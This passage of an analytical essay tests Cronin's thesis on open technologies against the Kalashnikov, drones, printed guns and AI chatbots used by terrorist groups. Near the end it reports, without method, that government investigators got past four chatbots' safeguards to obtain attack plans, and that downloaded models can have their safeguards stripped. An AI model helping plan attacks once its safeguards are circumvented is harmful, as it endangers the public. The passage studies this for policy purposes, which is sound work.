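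His own explanation is strategy. In *How a superpower can end up losing to the little guys* (2007), he argues that after 1945 strong powers built mechanized armies for open battle, while weaker opponents copied Mao's guerrilla methods and played for time. The article's figures support part of this. Strong actors won 76 percent of wars in which both sides fought the same way, directly or indirectly, while weak actors won 63 percent of wars in which the two approaches differed. But such mismatches rose only from 16.1 percent of wars in 1900–1949 to 22.2 percent in 1950–1998. If the win rates stayed constant, that shift would have raised the weaker side's share of victories by only about two and a half percentage points, so most of the increase needs another explanation.

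Decolonization is a strong candidate for explaining insurgent victories without the rifle. European empires came out of the Second World War poorer and faced nationalist movements with wide support, and they sometimes gave up colonies they could have kept fighting for. The effect of outside support is harder to separate from that of the rifle, because governments that sent Kalashnikovs often also sent money, advisers and other weapons. Arreguín-Toft found that strategy still made a difference when the weaker side received no outside help, but that result does not measure the effect of rifles.

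*Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars* (2025) finds that revolutionary socialist rebels fought longer and deadlier wars than other rebels but did not win more often, because governments mobilized against them just as strongly. These rebels were among the most likely to receive arms from the Soviet bloc. Guerrilla wars became much less common after the Cold War, even as weapons leaked from Soviet-bloc stockpiles. The Kalashnikov probably made many rebels harder to defeat, but the evidence that it helped them win is weak.

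### A quarter of a million deaths a year

In her roundtable reply, Cronin writes that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year, and cites Kahaner's 2006 *Washington Post* article and his book. The American Prospect's *Accept No Substitute* quotes the passage from the article, in which Kahaner calls the rifle "responsible for about a quarter-million deaths every year" without giving a source.

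Kahaner's number is almost certainly too high. IANSA, a network of groups campaigning against gun violence, cites the UN Secretary-General's figure of 260,000 people killed by small arms of every kind in 2021, or 45 percent of all violent deaths. The Small Arms Survey's *New update to the Global Violent Deaths (GVD) database* gives the same percentage for firearms. For his number to be right in such a year, Kalashnikovs would have to cause about 96 percent of these deaths, although they make up roughly 6 to 11 percent of the world's guns by the Survey's 2007 estimates.

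The UN's figures imply that armed conflict killed about 100,000 people a year from 2015 to 2021, including those killed by bombs and artillery. Even if Kalashnikovs had caused all of these deaths, they would have had to cause another 150,000 a year in ordinary homicides, many of which involve handguns, for the total to reach 250,000.

Campaigners were more careful at the time. In a June 2006 press release launching its report on the rifle, carried in Scoop's *AK-47*, the Control Arms campaign wrote only that the weapon killed "many thousands" a year. In the same release, on Amnesty International's site, IANSA's director expected 1.8 million deaths from all guns over five years, or 360,000 a year. Kahaner's figure may have started as an estimate for small arms in general. Even without it, the production figures are enough to support Cronin's argument that the Kalashnikov is exceptional.

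### Body armor and battlefield medicine

Stiles, citing Cronin's book, reports that the rifle's use against militaries is declining and that better body armor and medical care have reduced troop deaths. This fits the American record, in which about a quarter of those wounded in Vietnam died, compared with about a tenth in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tourniquets, faster surgery and armor plates that stop Kalashnikov bullets contributed to the drop.

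Village militias and police forces in poor countries can rarely afford such armor, and civilians almost never have it. Insurgents in Iraq also adapted by relying more on roadside bombs, which caused most American combat deaths there. Lower casualties did not guarantee success either. The Taliban, whose standard weapon was the Kalashnikov, outlasted the much better protected American forces and took Kabul in 2021.

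### Small-arms control

Governments have tried several kinds of arms control, though neither the roundtable reviewers nor Hammes or Stiles mentions any in Cronin's account of the Kalashnikov. Some efforts targeted existing guns. From 1995, South African and Mozambican police destroyed tens of thousands of guns from hidden caches left by Mozambique's civil war, while a church program in Mozambique exchanged weapons for tools and bicycles. Such projects remove weapons that people might use, but buy-backs tend to attract the oldest guns and achieve little where new ones keep arriving.

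Other efforts dealt with trade. The UN Programme of Action of 2001 commits governments to mark weapons, keep records, secure stockpiles and destroy surpluses, but it is not legally binding. The Arms Trade Treaty, a binding agreement in force since December 2014, requires exporters to assess the risk that buyers will commit serious abuses, and it bans some transfers outright. Of the two countries that Chivers named in 2010 as the main producers of Kalashnikovs, China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia never signed it. The United States signed without ratifying.

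There is little evidence that these measures have worked. Swissinfo's *Global firearm count surpasses one billion* reports that the number of small arms has doubled in twenty years. That probably overstates the growth, since the Small Arms Survey had already estimated 875 million in 2007, and many of the new guns belong to American civilians. Small Arms Survey (2024) found that the world's rate of violent deaths fell to 7.0 per 100,000 people in 2020, rose to 7.3 in 2021 and was on course for 7.6 by 2030. These figures are too broad to prove that control failed, because they cover every kind of weapon and mix crime with war.

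South-east Europe inherited large stocks of guns from Yugoslavia and Albania, and some of the rifles that terrorists used in Paris in November 2015 came from a Serbian factory. SEESAC, a regional arms-control body with EU funding, counted 3,511 firearm incidents in 2025 in its *Snapshot of Firearm Incidents in South East Europe*. Seizures made up 53 percent of them, or about 1,860. A count of seizures can rise because enforcement has improved or because more guns are in circulation.

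Unlike the anarchist bombings, the wave of violence that Cronin links to the Kalashnikov has not ended. The anti-colonial movements that made the rifle famous are gone, as are most of the Marxist ones, but jihadists took it up after them. In 2006, Control Arms predicted that it would remain the most widely used weapon in conflict zones for at least twenty years. When that period ended in June 2026, no other rifle had replaced it.

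## Applying the two cases to drones, printed guns and artificial intelligence

Cronin thinks today's technologies are spreading the way dynamite did. In her 2020 article, she wrote that individuals and small groups can now do things that for centuries required a well-funded and well-trained army. They are less competent than an army, but competent enough to kill people and affect politics. She groups these abilities under mobilization (gathering and directing supporters), reach (projecting force at a distance) and systems integration (making separate tools work together).

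### What small groups can now do

Cronin's main example of mobilization is the Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014. She writes that the group used social media to recruit more than 40,000 people worldwide and to frighten the Iraqi soldiers defending Mosul, according to Brown's review in the roundtable by Law and colleagues. Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist who also reviewed the book there, highlights one recruiter who reportedly spent up to seven hours a day on Skype with a single young woman. Social media let recruiters find people far away, but if a recruit can take that much work, it did not make persuading them easy.

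The Islamic State's small drones show what Cronin means by reach. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the group used cheap drones to drop explosives on Iraqi troops. General Raymond Thomas, then commander of US special operations forces, recalled a day when about 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Iraqi forces still retook the city in July 2017. The political effect was greater than the military one, because the group filmed its strikes for propaganda and showed that fighters without an air force could attack from above. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke's 2026 study of the Islamic State and AI, cites research that found the group had built its drone program without a state sponsor.

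The group also watched the battlefield with drones while it attacked with artillery and vehicle bombs, which is a simple form of systems integration. In a peaceful example from Cronin's book, students at the University of Virginia printed a drone and used an Android phone to navigate it, in about thirty hours and for less than $2,500. They had engineering training and a university workshop, so the price understates what the project required.

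### Drones and printed guns in use

Brown gives two cases of drones used as weapons, but neither is a good example of private citizens exploiting an open technology. In 2011 Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts, planned to bomb the Pentagon with remote-controlled model aircraft. Cronin accepted Brown's point that the plot shows armed drones are not very new, but Ferdaus got his explosives from undercover FBI agents and never launched an attack. Brown attributes the 2019 strike on Saudi oil facilities to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The United States blamed Iran itself, and UN investigators later doubted the Houthis' claim of responsibility. The Houthis' own long-range drones also rely on Iranian designs and parts, so they are closer to the Kalashnikov, which states gave to their allies, than to dynamite.

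Since the book appeared, drones have become common among larger armed groups. Hamas used small ones against Israeli border defenses in October 2023, and al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel has its own drone program. Such groups have money, specialists and places to practice. Lone attackers seldom have any of these and mostly use older weapons. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

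Skill also limits what groups can do with available parts. Broekaert and Clarke note that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse toward the end of the battle for Mosul because the group had lost so many of its engineers. They use printed guns to illustrate the difference between written instructions and knowledge gained through practice, since anyone can download a manual but making a working weapon takes experience.

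Cronin's book covers right-wing extremists and radical libertarians who share files for printed guns on encrypted platforms. Such files are hard to control. In 2013 the US State Department ordered an activist to take down the plans for a printed pistol, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Although 3D printing dates from the 1980s, extremists took it up only in recent years, after important patents had lapsed and printers had become cheap. This fits the item on Cronin's list about technologies that are no longer cutting-edge.

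Printed guns have had modest results so far. In October 2019 a far-right gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with homemade guns, some of which had printed parts. The guns jammed repeatedly, and he killed two people, far fewer than he had intended. In Myanmar, rebels made printed guns after the 2021 coup but preferred conventional rifles once they could get them. Printed guns are most useful where ordinary guns are scarce, and they lack the reliability that made the Kalashnikov attractive.

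### Are phones and printers like dynamite?

In a review for Air University Press, Ormsbee objects that social media and civilian drones were not made to destroy. The same objection applies to 3D printers. Ormsbee also doubts that Nobel and Kalashnikov could have failed to foresee violent uses of their inventions. Cronin wrote her roundtable reply to other critics and does not address this objection there, and no other reply to Ormsbee is known.

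The objection is strongest for social media, which injure nobody until someone acts on a message. It is weaker for drones. A civilian drone is harmless in itself, but it can carry an explosive past walls and guards, which makes an old weapon more useful. The objection largely fails for printed guns because the printer may be harmless, but it produces a firearm. The distinction still matters for policy because governments could license explosives, which few people needed, but could hardly license every phone.

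Spindel raised the related problem that dynamite and the Kalashnikov became emblems of the movements that used them, whereas a terrorist holding up a smartphone looks like billions of other people. Cronin answered several of Spindel's questions but not this one. Drones may be gaining some symbolic power through the footage they record. Phones and chatbots have little, so they lack one of the qualities that set dynamite and the Kalashnikov apart from other useful tools.

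### The forecast about artificial intelligence

According to Spindel, Cronin expected non-state groups to use autonomous and semi-autonomous systems but thought they were unlikely to get or adopt "full artificial intelligence". If that term means the advanced systems that companies and governments use, the forecast was wrong, because militants now use the same leading chatbots as everyone else. The forecast is hard to test if the term means a machine that matches people at every kind of thinking.

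The other half of the forecast has been more accurate, since ordinary commercial drones can steer themselves to some extent. Fully autonomous weapons have developed more slowly. Analysts have long worried that self-driving cars could be used as bombs, but Broekaert and Clarke report that no such attack has occurred. They also found no clear evidence that the Islamic State uses fully autonomous weapons. Researchers suspect that al-Qaeda's Sahel affiliate already modifies drones using AI, but there is little evidence for this.

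Cronin's general theory fits AI chatbots better than her specific forecast does. In 2020 she listed machine learning and "simple forms of artificial intelligence accessible to all" among the products of open innovation. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, but they sell access cheaply to the public, so a group no longer needs its own experts to use one. Cronin made her specific forecast three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and she has made no well-known statement revising it since.

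Broekaert and Clarke use her theory to explain why terrorists adopt particular tools. Their example is the attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025, in which a man inspired by the Islamic State drove a rented electric truck into a crowd. He had scouted the area with smart glasses and found the truck through a peer-to-peer rental service. The glasses, truck and rental service were all easy to get and use, as the theory predicts, but so are thousands of products that terrorists ignore. The truck caused most of the deaths, as trucks had in earlier attacks.

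Broekaert and Clarke draw on the Islamic State's magazines and its supporters' online discussions to examine the group's use of AI. Supporters began making propaganda images with AI in about 2023. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a video with an AI-generated newsreader, and others debated whether Islam allowed such tools. In June 2025, the magazine of the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan called AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that any of this had enlarged the group's audience or increased recruitment. Supporters also discussed explosives, drones and cyberattacks, but they mostly exchanged ideas and showed few results.

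Actual plots are a better test than online talk. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from a research center in The Hague, identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. This shows that plotters use chatbots, but not that any plot depended on one. People who plan attacks use the same tools as everyone else, so some would consult chatbots even if the answers did not help them. In one Vienna case, police arrested an 18-year-old whose chat logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot. Indian investigators allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 learned about explosives from both ChatGPT and YouTube, so it is hard to separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the videos.

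The strongest evidence that an armed organization uses AI widely comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both of its main factions used AI for weapons, planning, security and reviews of past missions, and had adopted it much faster than earlier research suggested. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members said they had begun using it years ago. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that each faction set up a dedicated AI unit and that leaders used a projector to demonstrate the tools to their top people.

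It is less clear how much the group gained. One former fighter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Yet The Decoder describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Eighteen fighters died in training, and eight made the jump. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research and that, for now, AI may help such groups only with planning attacks and solving technical problems. Former members can describe what they used and whether they thought it helped, but to find out whether it made attacks deadlier, researchers would have to compare similar units with and without AI, or the same unit before and after it adopted AI.

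In a CSIS brief, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian predict that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with low-skilled attackers becoming modestly more competent. AI can organize information and suggest solutions, but many attacks fail because the attackers panic, lack experience or make practical mistakes. The brief also warns that modest gains can matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks. Boko Haram is such a group. Juelich's interviews do not refute this forecast, since a group can use a tool constantly and gain only a little from it. But they weaken the brief's view that terrorist organizations are conservative about technology, at least when the technology is cheap and easy to try.

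Broekaert and Clarke similarly think AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to more likely ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. They also expect small improvements to add up. Their view is more cautious than Cronin's comparison with dynamite suggests, because dynamite gave bombers far more destructive power than gunpowder had, while a chatbot mostly saves its users time and effort.

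### What makers can still control

Nobel could not know who used his dynamite after he sold it, but Spindel points out that many makers today can know who uses their products. Her example, from Cronin's book, is the Chinese company DJI, whose drones sent it location data whenever someone launched them. The US military stopped using the drones in 2017, and terrorists may share its worry about who can see their data. Ormsbee similarly points out that software companies can fix faults and ban users.

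Cronin dislikes this sort of control for other reasons. She calls it "the new feudalism", because customers buy a device while the company keeps the software and collects their data. But the same connection also lets the company cut off a terrorist. The stronger privacy rules she favors could make misuse harder to detect, and she does not discuss this conflict in her roundtable reply.

Companies that run AI models on their own computers have much of this control. They can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts and change a model for every user at once. None of this was possible with a crate of dynamite. This control works only if the safeguards hold and staff act on warnings. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that investigators for the US Congress triggered the safeguards of four leading chatbots and then got around them. Broekaert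 and Clarke write that OpenAI failed to act properly on conversations it had flagged before the 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

Downloadable models are much closer to the historical cases. Once people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, see how anyone uses them or stop users from removing the safeguards. Broekaert and Clarke quote an Islamic State supporter who recommends such models because they do not send a user's questions to companies that might tell the police. The Soviet Union could not recall the Kalashnikov either, but making more rifles took factories and steel, while copying a model costs almost nothing.

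CSIS counted 368,944 text-generating models on one sharing site in May 2026. It judges that the newest downloadable models are probably not far behind those of the big companies. Broekaert and Clarke say the models people run on their own machines are often significantly less powerful. Both can be right, because the best downloadable models usually need more computing power than a home computer has. Broekaert and Clarke add that a weaker model may be good enough for terrorists, who can accept less precision than an army can.

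Most control over these models has to come before release. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack. Distributors can still remove a dangerous model from their sites, which slows its spread but does not remove the copies people already have.

### Cronin's lessons and her middle way

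Cronin concludes from the history of dynamite that a new technology is hard to contain when it is useful and will, in words that Brown quotes, "make many people lots of money". She therefore wants governments to change companies' incentives, and makers to learn how people could misuse their products and disclose the risks. Her 2020 article also warned that, without ethical restraints, companies competing over AI could accidentally start an arms race.

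Cronin argues that regulation need not stifle innovation. In the article, she proposes security standards for internet-connected devices, better privacy protection and legal rights over personal data. She also wants countries to cooperate and citizens to become digitally literate so that they are harder to manipulate. Most of these measures would protect people from hacking and propaganda. They would do less against armed drones and printed guns, which are closer to the weapons in her historical chapters.

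Cronin argues that the armed forces can no longer lead digital innovation, so they should work with hobbyists and commercial inventors. She would let technical specialists move in and out of military service without penalty, and she criticizes a contracting system that most start-ups cannot survive. She opposes forcing companies to serve military aims, which she says Russia and China do.

Cronin calls her general approach a middle way. She opposes both the repressive power of authoritarian states and the "laissez-faire approach" of the United States, which she thinks leaves people unprotected from dangerous individuals and small groups. She cites the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, as one result. The attack shows how social media can mobilize a crowd, but it is an awkward example of violence "from below" because President Trump had called supporters to Washington that day.

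Avant had warned about this sort of case, arguing that Cronin trusts states too much, since political leaders spread falsehoods online and governments use drones for targeted killings. Cronin replied that her book criticizes China and describes abuses by American and Soviet authorities, but that assessing states is not its main purpose. Her reply is a fair defense of the book's choice of subject, but a less convincing defense of her policy advice, which would give governments more to do.

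Avant added that the same features also serve peaceful uses, so saying that regulation is not strangulation does not explain how to regulate well. Cronin admits in the book that policymakers lack technical skill. In her reply, she repeats the case for a middle way without answering the practical question of how to regulate well.

Avant's third point was that companies and civil society groups also govern technology. Cronin answered that a study of internet governance would be a different book. She listed organizations that work on robotics and AI, from UN bodies to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but did not say what they could achieve. Later events support Avant's point. AI companies now make many of the daily decisions about which requests to refuse and which users to report. In April 2026 a contractor for OpenAI announced a service to support users who show signs of radicalization.

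The recommendations in CSIS's brief come close to a practical version of the middle way. For AI systems used in counterterrorism, CSIS recommends that independent experts under government oversight audit companies' claims, instead of relying on voluntary assurances. It also recommends that companies have some obligation to prevent their models from helping to create chemical and biological weapons, with independent tests. It warns that governments could turn surveillance meant for terrorists into a wider system of political control, a danger of which the Palmer Raids were a cruder example.

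The United States has not yet settled on such rules. The companies GAO tested largely said they were still refining their systems, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans hearings on AI risks after the new Congress meets in January 2027.
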